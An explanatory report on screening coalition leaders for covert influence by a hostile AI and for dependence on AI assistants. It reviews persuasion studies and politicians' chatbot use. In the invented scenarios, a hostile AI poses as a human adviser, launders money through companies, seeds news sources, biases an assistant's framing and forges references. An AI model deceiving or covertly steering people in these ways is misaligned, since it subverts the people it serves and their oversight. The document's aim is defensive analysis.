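# Screening Human Leaders for Hidden AI Influence and Dependence

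## The problem and the tools that exist

Screening leaders for hidden AI influence means investigating whether an AI system is steering the people who head an organisation, without the organisation's knowledge. A coalition (people, parties, organisations or states acting together) needs such screening when it opposes an AI system that it considers hostile and that can persuade, pay and deceive people through digital channels. The hostile AI can reach the coalition's leaders through the staff they employ, the news they read, the donations they accept and the software they use. No one has tested a procedure for finding out whether it has done so. A coalition can draw on practices that governments built against spies, undeclared lobbyists and disloyal employees, and on recent experiments on how far AI systems move people's opinions.

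A hostile AI has good reason to concentrate on leaders. In a coalition with 100,000 members and a council of nine that decides by majority, a campaign that moves one member in a hundred changes 1,000 minds but alters no decision unless a vote was very close. If the council is split five to four, moving one councillor from the majority reverses the outcome. Leaders also choose staff, set agendas and speak for the coalition in negotiations, so a steered leader can do harm without having to win a public argument.

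An AI system could also cultivate a leader and the people around them, such as a chief of staff or a brother-in-law, all at once. *What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI* (Kremidas-Courtney, 2026) compares chatbots with case officers, the intelligence employees who recruit and run agents, and points out that even a skilled officer works one relationship at a time. The comparison is a columnist's analogy rather than a finding, but the difference in capacity doesn't depend on it.

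### Influence, reliance and dependence

Hidden influence occurs when the hostile AI steers a leader's decisions without the knowledge of the coalition and, often, of the leader. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deceit to bypass that process. If the hostile AI publishes an argument under its own name and it convinces a leader, the coalition has a political disagreement and may want a new leader, but it doesn't need an investigator. If the AI sends the same argument through an invented consultant, the influence is hidden and the coalition does need one.

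A principal is the party on whose behalf a person or an AI system acts. A person is witting if they know they serve another party's interests and unwitting if they don't. Real cases can fall in between. For example, an adviser may know that an outsider pays for their reports but wrongly believe the client is a hedge fund. Intelligence services call this a false-flag recruitment, and it works because the recruit is honest about everything except the client's identity, which they have wrong.

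A leader relies on an AI tool when they use it regularly but can explain what it contributes, check it and do without it. They depend on it when they can no longer judge, check or decide without it. Neither condition requires a hostile party. A leader may depend entirely on an honest assistant, but this still leaves the coalition vulnerable, because whoever gains control of the assistant also gains considerable influence over the leader. A leader can also be influenced without depending on AI, for example through a bribe. A coalition therefore has to look for influence and dependence separately.

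### Four channels

Steering can reach a leader through advisers, information sources, money or AI assistants. These four channels cover most of what a coalition could investigate. The examples that follow are invented.

In an example of the adviser channel, a deputy chief of staff has for two years taken advice on energy policy from the hostile AI, which poses as a retired engineer and contacts her only through messages and occasional voice calls. She writes her own memos to the leader and has never taken outside money, and she would truthfully say so under oath.

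A hostile AI can influence a leader through information sources without any personal relationship. Suppose a leader reads a summary of members' opinions each morning. An aide compiles it honestly from posts on forums and articles in local newsletters, but the AI writes roughly a third of that material. After some months, the leader concludes that the membership is tired of the fight and wants a settlement.

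In a hypothetical case of influence through money, a small foundation supports the research institute a leader founded before entering politics. A hostile AI earned the foundation's money by trading and passed it through three companies, but the foundation's director believes it came from a software fortune. The grants grow in years when the leader's speeches soften, and nobody ever asks the leader for anything.

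In the last example, a leader has an AI assistant draft the options before each important vote. Every statement in the drafts is true, but the option that suits the hostile AI comes with fuller evidence and a more workable timetable. The assistant may have a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to favour a particular principal, or it may have drawn on web pages that the hostile AI wrote. Some government ministers already use chatbots for an hour or two a day.

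### What experiments show about AI influence

How seriously to take these examples depends partly on how much an AI system can change a person's views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people they tried to persuade. In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

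| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control group | Further shift produced by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, they were still 4.1 points behind.

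The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated closely with how much opinions moved, more so than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor judges of honesty. Their sense that a partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were false. This suggests that a leader's assurance that they would have noticed being misled is weak evidence that they weren't.

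The AI also changed what people did, though the stakes were low. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years raised it by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. One conversation is therefore unlikely to capture anybody. A hostile AI would need continuing contact, and the researchers leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

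Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied continuing contact in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through open persuasion, Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

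That argument is reassuring for the general public but less so for leaders, who spend much of their working day listening to people argue for things. If a hostile AI reaches a leader through a trusted adviser, the adviser can make its case openly and at length, in a meeting scheduled for the purpose, rather than slipping it into talk about something else. Only the source of the case has to stay hidden. Velez and colleagues tested concealed argument but not open argument from a concealed principal, which is closer to what a coalition should fear.

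Some evidence suggests that this kind of concealment works. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them reduces its effect, on 60 British policy issues chosen because AI persuasion had worked on them before. One form of the notice showed the chatbot's instructions word for word. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research has not found that merely labeling a message as AI-written weakens persuasion. Leaders may therefore get some protection from knowing what an AI was trying to achieve, but very little from knowing only that it wrote a memo.

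Other researchers have studied biased assistants that help with a task. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, without telling them which they had. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) summarises the results: opinions and budget allocations shifted toward the chatbot's bias, even when it ran against the participant's own party. Knowing about AI protected participants only weakly against this influence, and recognising the bias helped little. The crowdsourced study itself tested seemingly neutral chatbots that framed the US budget in terms of a value such as fiscal conservatism, and concluded that such framing can shape civic judgments without any false statement. Biases that nobody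 deliberately introduced may also matter. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,523 Americans, reports that the political positions models express on everyday questions influence users' attitudes.

The experiment closest to a leader's working conditions used professionals. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (October 2026), reported a trial in which 50 experienced analysts worked through a data set with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, and then delivered a policy recommendation. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial, they had to decide whether to expand or end a fictional advice programme for farms. The analysts faced four choices of method, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour, and the agent made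 the best honest case it could for that answer. The analysts did not know that the agent's preference had been set this way.

The analysts followed the agent on 86% of the choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. Prior opinions gave limited protection. According to Mediafax, 60% of analysts who had already stated a preference switched when the agent argued for the other answer, and 6% switched when it agreed with them.

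The effect on the final recommendation is less clear. The agent's lean on that question moved recommendations by 17 points, but in so small a group the difference could be chance (p = 0.069). The recommendation also depended on the earlier choices of method. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on those choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An assistant can strongly influence a decision it leaves to its user through a dozen small decisions about what to count and compare.

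The analysts' later accounts of their choices matter most for screening. They remembered most of their choices accurately, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None had a reason to hide the agent's role. An interviewer who asked these analysts whether anyone had influenced their work would have received sincere but misleading answers.

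None of these experiments tested political leaders. Most participants were online volunteers talking with a stranger about an issue they had no power over. The analysts were choosing between two reasonable answers for a programme that did not exist, so they lost nothing by deferring. A leader has firmer views, a reputation to protect, opponents who will attack a bad decision and long practice at being lobbied. Knowledge may also help a little in resisting persuasion, since the AI's lead over human persuaders in the Hackenburg experiments was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the less informed. But a leader decides more questions in a week than anyone can study properly, and delegates much of the groundwork. The experiments make the four channels plausible but do not establish how likely any of them is to work on a head of government or a party chair.

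### Whether it has happened

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI system deliberately capturing a political leader. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of any AI persuasion outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to the technology. The November 2026 US midterm elections fit that view. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* puts spending on AI-generated advertisements at over $187 million, much of it for candidates who lost, and reports that US intelligence agencies judged foreign efforts to sway voters to be minimal.

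The nearest thing to an example of hidden AI influence at the top of a government is the set of tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes how observers worked out a formula that reproduced the tariff figures and matched the answer several chatbots gave when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch calls the example "admittedly unprovable". Even if the formula did come from chatbots, their answers included warnings that it was crude. Nobody suggests that the chatbots were pursuing an aim of their own, so at most this would be a case of careless use.

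People can reasonably disagree about how reassuring the lack of cases is. The failure of mass campaigns is weak evidence about attempts on individuals, which leave fewer traces. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that people targeted by such operations have an incentive to keep quiet about it. A party that discovered a compromised leader would have the same incentive, and an unwitting leader would have nothing to report. As a result, nobody can estimate how common the condition is, and without at least a rough estimate, the results of even a good test are hard to interpret.

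### Three existing practices and what they assume

Governments have long screened people for hidden loyalties, and three of their practices come close to what a coalition would need. The first is the security clearance, which is permission to see secret material. Before granting one, a government investigates the person's history, finances, foreign contacts and conduct, then judges whether the risk is acceptable.

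The US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political work on behalf of a foreign government, party, company or individual to register with the Justice Department and report their activities and payments. The law relies largely on agents to come forward, with penalties for those who do not.

Insider-threat programs combine computer logs, personnel records and reports from colleagues to find employees who may be about to misuse access they already have. US agencies that handle classified information have had to run such programs since 2011.

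All three were developed to counter human adversaries, and they share assumptions that would not hold for a hostile AI. One is that a person or a state is ultimately behind the influence. Investigators look for a foreign relative, an embassy contact, or a paymaster with a name and a nationality. The retired engineer in the adviser example has none of these, and a declaration form for foreign principals has no obvious box for him.

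The practices also depend on the person under scrutiny usually knowing whom they serve. Registration works only if they do, since people can declare only what they know. Clearance interviews and insider-threat programs depend on it too, because they look for lies, secretive habits or a guilty change of routine. Investigators sometimes uncover people who were duped, but usually by working back from a handler they have already identified. The deputy chief of staff is not lying, and the case of the analysts who repeated their agent's arguments as their own suggests that her state of mind would be quite ordinary.

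A clearance investigator checks a person's account against bank statements, employment histories, references and travel records, assuming that the adversary wrote few of them. Forgery has always been a risk, but it used to be slow and expensive, and a call to the old employer would often expose a false past. A hostile AI that can write a third of a coalition's newsletters can also produce the references, company filings and ten years of plausible correspondence, and can pose as the employer when the investigator calls.

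## Telling ordinary use of AI from disqualifying dependence

A coalition has to decide what would disqualify a leader before it investigates anyone. Using AI can't be enough to disqualify someone, because too many leaders do it. In the Netherlands, journalists ran the opening speeches of all 150 members of the House of Representatives through a detector of AI-written text, and found that 68 members had delivered speeches containing it. *Nearly half of Dutch lawmakers used AI-generated text in parliamentary speeches* (News, 2026) reports that all 68 acknowledged using AI, but said they mainly used it to shorten texts, improve sentences or refine arguments. The journalists ignored any text that the detector rated as less than 50% AI-generated, so the true number may be higher. A ban on AI users would disqualify nearly half the members of a parliament like that one, so the coalition needs a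 way to tell ordinary use from dependence.

### How political leaders use chatbots

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat, if only for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether the government should be thinking the exact opposite. Euronews' *Primeiro-ministro sueco usa IA para tomar decisões no governo* (2025) also reports that his spokesman told critics the prime minister used the tools for general analysis and never sent them security-sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, who studies responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that the more people rely on AI for simple things, the greater the risk of overconfidence. Asking for the opposite view is a good habit, but whether it protected or weakened Kristersson's judgement depends on what he did with the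 answers, which neither side described.

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary until September 2025, left slightly more evidence. *New Scientist* obtained seven of his ChatGPT prompts through a freedom-of-information request. He had asked which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" means and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. AlgorithmWatch reports that the government refused later requests for longer lists as "vexatious". Most of the seven prompts look trivial, but the one about small businesses may not be, because a minister who relies on a chatbot to explain the causes of a problem also lets it shape much of the policy.

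Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude. He gives the chatbot unsorted thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks about the result and tries again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his capacity as minister. Both accounts can be true only if using a chatbot to think about his ministry counts as private use.

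British ministers have made a similar distinction. According to the answer to another information request, reported by Tech.eu in June 2026, neither the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025. Both use AI privately, Narayan for what he has called "core research". A government spokesperson said officials were using AI tools to support the work ministers direct. A minister can therefore truthfully report no use of AI while reading AI-assisted briefings every day.

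Members of the US Congress are more open about it. The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT*, which summarises a *Washington Post* investigation from August 2026, describes Senator Tuberville asking ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid while driving across Alabama. Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying houses while he worked on a housing bill, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has looked up demographic information. Staff in other members' offices go further. One aide drafts amendments with Microsoft's Copilot, and in another office Claude runs the communications budget. Congress has rules on using AI, including one that humans must do the final review of legislation, but most of the aides who spoke to the *Post* did not know them. The summary of one member's amendment to a defence bill still contained a line from the chatbot's window.

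In October 2026, the press reported on a study of undisclosed AI text in the Swedish parliament. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on parliamentary texts from before the chatbot era and on AI-written versions of them, then ran it on newer documents. It flagged at least one paragraph in 9.4% of Swedish motions from the 2025–26 session and in 15.5% of British written statements from early 2026. None of the documents disclosed AI use. The real rates are probably a little lower, since the classifier also flagged 1.0% of Swedish motions and 2.4% of British statements from before chatbots were public. Classifying each document as a whole produced almost no false alarms and flagged 6.5% of the newer Swedish motions and 2.1% of the newer British statements.

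A detector of this kind can't show who used AI or what for. A leader who asked a chatbot which side to take and then wrote the speech by hand would score zero, while one who decided alone and had a chatbot polish the wording would score high. Politicians' own sense of what is acceptable has a similar flaw. Jan Riise, a Swedish Green member of parliament, distinguishes using AI for research from asking it to draft a whole proposal, according to Mediafax's *Politicienii folosesc inteligența artificială pentru discursuri și legi fără să spună alegătorilor*. In CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), the Canadian Liberal Ben Carr calls an entirely AI-written speech "somewhat problematic" but sees nothing wrong with using AI to collect one's thoughts. These distinctions are nearly the reverse of what is needed to spot hidden influence, because a speech is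 usually worded after the decision is made, while research and collecting one's thoughts come before it.

In the most recent case, in November 2026, a newspaper published a photograph of an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, consulting ChatGPT on a train about a draft of his address to the Welsh Labour conference. Rowe's *No 10 insists PM writes 'most of his own speeches'* reports that the chatbot preferred a passage that moved from miners to their families and the wider community, and suggested making the draft more emotive. Downing Street said that the aide had only wanted feedback on a finished draft, and the suggestions reportedly went unused. Burnham's speech did move from industry to the clubs, choirs and sports teams that grew up around it, but the draft may already have done so, and any Labour speech in Wales might do the same. Without dated drafts and the saved conversation,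 nobody outside the office can tell whether the chatbot changed the speech.

The amount of use doesn't settle the question in any of these cases. Wildberger's two hours, with pauses for thought between rounds, may well be reliance, while a leader who asks one question the night before a vote and follows the answer is closer to dependence. Heavy use does give a corrupted assistant more opportunities to steer the leader, but a coalition also needs to know how the use has affected the leader's judgement.

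### How AI use can weaken judgement

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems where the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers varied whether its advice was correct. Correct advice raised scores, while wrong advice lowered them below those of people who had no AI. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call it cognitive surrender when the AI's answer replaces the user's judgement instead of supporting it.

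People with access to AI also become less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer a question. With access to AI advice, they almost never declined, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it and got fewer right. Financial incentives partly corrected this, which suggests that AI had reduced their willingness to think rather than their ability. Leaders who expect to defend their decisions in person also have something at stake, so the prospect of a test may reduce this effect even before the test is held.

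Losing an ability would be more serious, and the best measurements of that come from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in a *Lancet* journal, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres who had begun using AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies but still did some examinations without it. The doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of their unaided examinations afterwards. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such evidence, treats the result as a reason for further research and not as proof that the doctors lost skill, because it comes from a single before-and-after comparison and other changes could explain the drop.

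A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the period with AI, 26.7% during it and 27.2% after. The rates for inexperienced doctors were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no different from the first. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final measurement, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it in other examinations when they were measured, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI.

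In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any of these kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture (the category most likely to include politics), and under 1% of those on software.

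They also found that the assistant distorted users' beliefs mostly by agreeing with what they already thought, and seldom by making things up. Users rated the risky conversations higher than average. A leader's satisfaction with an assistant is therefore not evidence that it is good for them, and an assistant that flatters a leader can do damage even if it has no agenda of its own.

These findings transfer poorly to politicians. An endoscopist does hundreds of similar examinations whose results can be counted, while a party leader makes perhaps a dozen important decisions a year, and people may still be arguing about them a decade later. Few leaders have a record of how good their judgement was before they used AI. Sharma and colleagues studied anonymous consumers one conversation at a time, so they could not see whether anyone was losing independence over months, and they were not looking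 for an assistant built to capture its user. The research establishes that people can hand over their judgement while feeling surer of themselves, but it does not provide a rate that a coalition could apply to its own council.

### Five criteria

No government or party appears to have published a standard for when a leader's use of AI becomes disqualifying. The five criteria below are a new synthesis of the research above and the guidelines in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, which Helming and Marsh wrote for AlgorithmWatch in June 2026. Nobody has tested the criteria as a set. The guidelines sensibly limit scrutiny to uses where the chatbot could affect the goal, whose interests count, the account of causes, the options or the justification. Spell-checking and copying figures into a table don't need scrutiny.

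| Criterion | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|
| The leader can explain the decision unaided | With no device or aide present, the leader gives the reasons, the best rejected option and a fact that would have changed the decision |
| Others can trace what the AI contributed | A note of the leader's own view from before the first prompt, the saved conversation, and a list of what the leader accepted and rejected |
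| There is an independent second source | A person or document that reached a view without the same AI, and that the leader consulted before deciding |
| The leader can stop using the tool | A recent stretch of ordinary work without it, including at least one important decision made on time |
| The leader discloses the use | A statement of which tools the leader uses, for which decisions and for which part of the work |

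The ability to explain a decision comes first because a leader who lacks it cannot negotiate, answer critics or notice when circumstances have changed. But it has a serious weakness as evidence, because a good explanation shows that the leader understands the decision but does not show where the decision came from. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, the analysts could justify their choices well, and most of them did so with the AI agent's arguments.

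Tracing the AI's contribution partly fills that gap. It also protects innocent leaders, who otherwise can offer only their word. If Burnham's aide had kept the draft from before the train journey, Downing Street could have settled the argument quickly.

The second source has to be independent of the AI, which is hard to ensure. Helming and Marsh advise that when several colleagues have used chatbots and agree, a team should suspect a shared influence instead of assuming a consensus. Asking the same chatbot again doesn't solve the problem, since AlgorithmWatch got opposite readings of the evidence when it changed the party of the politician asking. Independent checking also takes a lot of expert time. TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* mentions a member who received wrong legal advice from an AI tool, after which legal experts needed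 two days to demonstrate the error. A coalition can do that for a treaty or a change of strategy, but not for every press release.

Leaders need to be able to work without an AI tool because it may change or become unavailable. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, points to outages, sudden model changes and pressure from vendors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). The British government's assistant, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, but officials were winding it down by October. Sharma and colleagues' scale of reliance is useful for deciding how much dependence is too much. People with mild reliance check the AI habitually and feel some discomfort without it, but function normally. Those with moderate reliance have difficulty functioning without it, and those with severe reliance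 can't function at all. Reliance should count against a leader only if they have difficulty reaching decisions without the AI, not if they merely feel discomfort.

A coalition should apply the disclosure criterion most gently, because most institutions have never asked for disclosure. European Parliament staff have had to disclose AI use since 2024, but members don't have to. In Westminster, only one member had gone on record as using AI for speeches by the time of LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* in October 2026. A leader's silence therefore proves little, and the coalition should count it against them only after asking directly. AlgorithmWatch's note on its own research is a good model of an answer. It states that one author used AI for research, argument and writing, while the other used it only for a final check and had the last word on framing. This shows readers who was in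 charge, which an "AI-assisted" label would not.

The criteria shouldn't carry equal weight. A leader who repeatedly cannot explain important decisions, or cannot make them without the tool, is dependent by definition and should not hold a post in which those decisions matter. If records or second sources are missing, the coalition can't tell whether the leader is dependent, and the leader should have a chance to correct the problem. Failure to disclose becomes disqualifying when the leader lies in answer to a direct question. Even then, the lie shows only that the coalition can't trust the leader's account, and it may have more to do with embarrassment than with dependence.

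### Three tests, in order

The coalition should begin with the least intrusive test, a written record of a decision. Helming and Marsh recommend a short record of what the chatbot contributed and where it influenced the work, what the user accepted or treated with scepticism, and whether the user considered other ways of framing the issue. One named person owns the work and a different person checks the record. If the owner cannot name any alternative they considered or anything they accepted or rejected, the check was a formality.

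Their worked example adds a step even more useful for screening. An official named Alex must brief a minister on traffic congestion. Before opening a chatbot, Alex lists the people affected and the main trade-offs from the department's own files, and sends the list to a manager. Afterwards both can see how Alex's view has changed, and ask why. A coalition leader could likewise write half a page and give it to the checker before the first prompt. It should be on paper or in a system that the assistant can't reach, because a leader in a hurry will be tempted to let the AI write the record as well. It is unknown whether such records change anyone's behaviour, and AlgorithmWatch itself asks whether documentation might only create paperwork.

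The next test is an oral defence. An examiner who has read the record chooses one important decision from the past two months and gives the leader a day's notice. The leader comes without devices or aides and talks for about half an hour. The examiner asks for the strongest case against the decision, the fact that would reverse it if proved false, and anything the AI suggested that the leader turned down. The examiner then asks what the leader would have done if the budget were half as large or an ally had pulled out. A leader who has only memorised an argument can rarely answer such questions. A leader can repeat the AI's reasoning and still pass, since leaders often repeat what their advisers say, but should know where the reasoning came from.

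Some politicians can speak well about things they barely understand, while others understand a great deal but speak badly. The examiner can allow for this by also asking the leader to defend an older decision, preferably from before they used AI. If both defences are vague, the leader may be inarticulate or badly prepared, but AI is probably not the cause. It is more worrying if the leader defends the older decision much better, although differences in memory or interest in the subject could also explain this.

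A trial period without the tool comes last because it is the most disruptive. Two weeks would normally be long enough to include one real decision, and the coalition should avoid scheduling the trial during crises or negotiations. The leader's immediate staff also have to stop using AI for the leader's decisions, or the leader will still receive its output through them, as British ministers may. Work will probably be slower and memos shorter, but the signs of dependence are decisions that the leader postpones without another reason, passes to someone else or secretly takes to a different chatbot.

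The Norwegian trial suggests two cautions. If lost ability returns after the tool is gone, the first few days will reveal more than the last few, and it is encouraging if a leader struggles at first and then recovers. Individual results are also noisy. Although the endoscopists' overall performance did not change, six of the 13 did worse after the AI than before it, five did better and two stayed about the same. Most had done around a hundred examinations or more in each phase, whereas a leader makes only two or three decisions in a fortnight. This test can therefore detect a leader who is unable to work without AI, but not one whose judgement has worsened by a fifth.

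### Three invented leaders

Suppose that a coalition of unions and small parties applies the criteria to three of its leaders.

| Criterion | Head of policy (three hours of AI use a day) | Party chairman (ten minutes a week) | Chief negotiator (one hour a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the decision unaided | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI's contribution is traceable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent second source | Yes | No | No |
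| Can stop using the tool | Yes, but works more slowly | No | Not for foreign correspondence |
| Discloses the use | Yes | No | Yes |

The head of policy has recommended supporting a bill to license data centres. In the half-page she wrote before her first prompt, she favoured the bill and listed two worries. The saved conversation shows that the assistant raised a third, that small hospitals would need licences too, and drafted an exemption for them. She called a hospital administrator, accepted the worry and rejected the exemption as too broad. In the oral defence she recounts this from memory and names the compliance cost at which she would have opposed the bill. During the trial period her memos arrive a day late, but she makes both decisions that fall due. She passes, and the coalition has no reason to ask her to use AI less.

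A party chairman hardly uses AI, but on the evening before each council meeting he asks a chatbot how to vote on the motions he hasn't read. He tells colleagues that he has "read up", and he keeps no record of the chats. Asked to defend his vote to freeze the legal fund, he fluently gives three reasons but cannot name the alternative the council considered or say what the freeze would cost. Asked about a merger he negotiated in 2021, he talks in detail for twenty minutes. During the trial period, he asks to postpone one vote and votes the same way as his deputy on the other. Nothing suggests that a hostile AI has steered him, but anyone who gained control of the chatbot would gain a vote on the council, even if he used it for only ten minutes a week.

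The chief negotiator is harder to judge. She deals with a foreign ministry whose language she reads poorly, and an assistant translates and summarises its letters. She defends her positions well, keeps full records and has told the council what she does. However, the colleague who checks her work reads the same translations, and during the trial period she cannot work on the foreign correspondence. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill is disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on them. Someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS loses nothing that matters in this sense. The negotiator, however, relies on the translations for her only view of the other side, and if one of them slightly softened a threat, the coalition could lose a concession.

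The coalition shouldn't remove her on that evidence. It could hire a human translator to retranslate a sample of the letters, chosen by someone else, and repeat the trial with the translator available. If she negotiates normally, her judgement is sound and the coalition only lacked a translator. If the translator finds that the assistant has repeatedly altered the meaning in one direction, the coalition should investigate the assistant rather than her dependence on it.

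### Advisers, bans and handicaps

Leaders have always relied on advisers. Few ministers could reconstruct a pension formula without the official who wrote it, and nobody calls them unfit for that reason. The oral defence should therefore cover purposes and trade-offs rather than technical detail. Sharma and colleagues likewise treat deference as harmless unless it distorts what people believe, value or do. But human advisers have names and reputations, and the council can question them. Advisers also tend to disagree with one another, while a dozen leaders consulting the same chatbot may all receive the same framing and take it for common sense.

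A leader who cannot decide anything without one particular chief of staff would also fail most of these criteria, and arguably should. The objection does point to a drawback, since a strict examiner will sometimes flag leaders who have never understood their briefs, with or without AI, and whom the members elected anyway. Comparing a recent decision with an older one helps to distinguish these leaders from those who depend on AI, but the coalition may still learn things about its leadership that it would have preferred not to know.

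A ban would also handicap the coalition against an opponent that is itself an AI. According to Stokel-Walker, the British government reported that its tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses on water policy in about two hours for £240, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the result. A coalition that read such material by hand would not finish before the decision was due. The benefit to a leader's own judgement is less certain. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of AI help with open-ended diagnosis, which is probably the nearest medical equivalent to a political decision. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the trial shows that people may gain little from using a tool that performs well on its own.

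The criteria don't require a ban on AI use, and the head of policy meets them while using AI for three hours a day. A ban might also make screening harder. Officials in Berlin and London have already shown how easily a minister's chatbot use can fall outside official business, and leaders under a ban would have good reason to describe their own use as private. They would also stop keeping the records that the first test depends on.

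Limiting which AI tools leaders use makes more sense than limiting how many hours they use them. On 26 October 2026 Sweden's government barred its employees from using the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers because it worried about where sensitive data would end up. Jauns.lv's *Zviedrijas valdība aizliedz izmantot "ChatGPT" un "Claude"* reports that the government recommended Copilot, which had passed a security review, and let a limited number of staff keep using ChatGPT and Claude through a government platform. A coalition could adopt the same arrangement to guard against hidden AI influence. It would approve the assistants it has examined, forbid any that the hostile AI runs or could alter, and let leaders use the approved ones as much as they like, provided they can still explain what they decided.

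## Choosing who screens and giving them authority

An examiner needs authority to question a party leader about past decisions or take away the leader's chatbot for two weeks. Leaders are the hardest people to screen because they usually outrank their screeners. They approve the screening budget, influence the screeners' careers and can complain that a check is taking too long. An analyst who refuses a background check loses the job, but when a leader refuses, someone more junior has to decide whether to challenge the refusal.

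### Why elected leaders are usually exempt

In the United States, the president, the vice-president and members of Congress can see secret material because of their office, but their staff need clearances. The president can also give other people access. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered interim top-secret clearances, valid for up to six months, for White House staff whose background investigations were unfinished.

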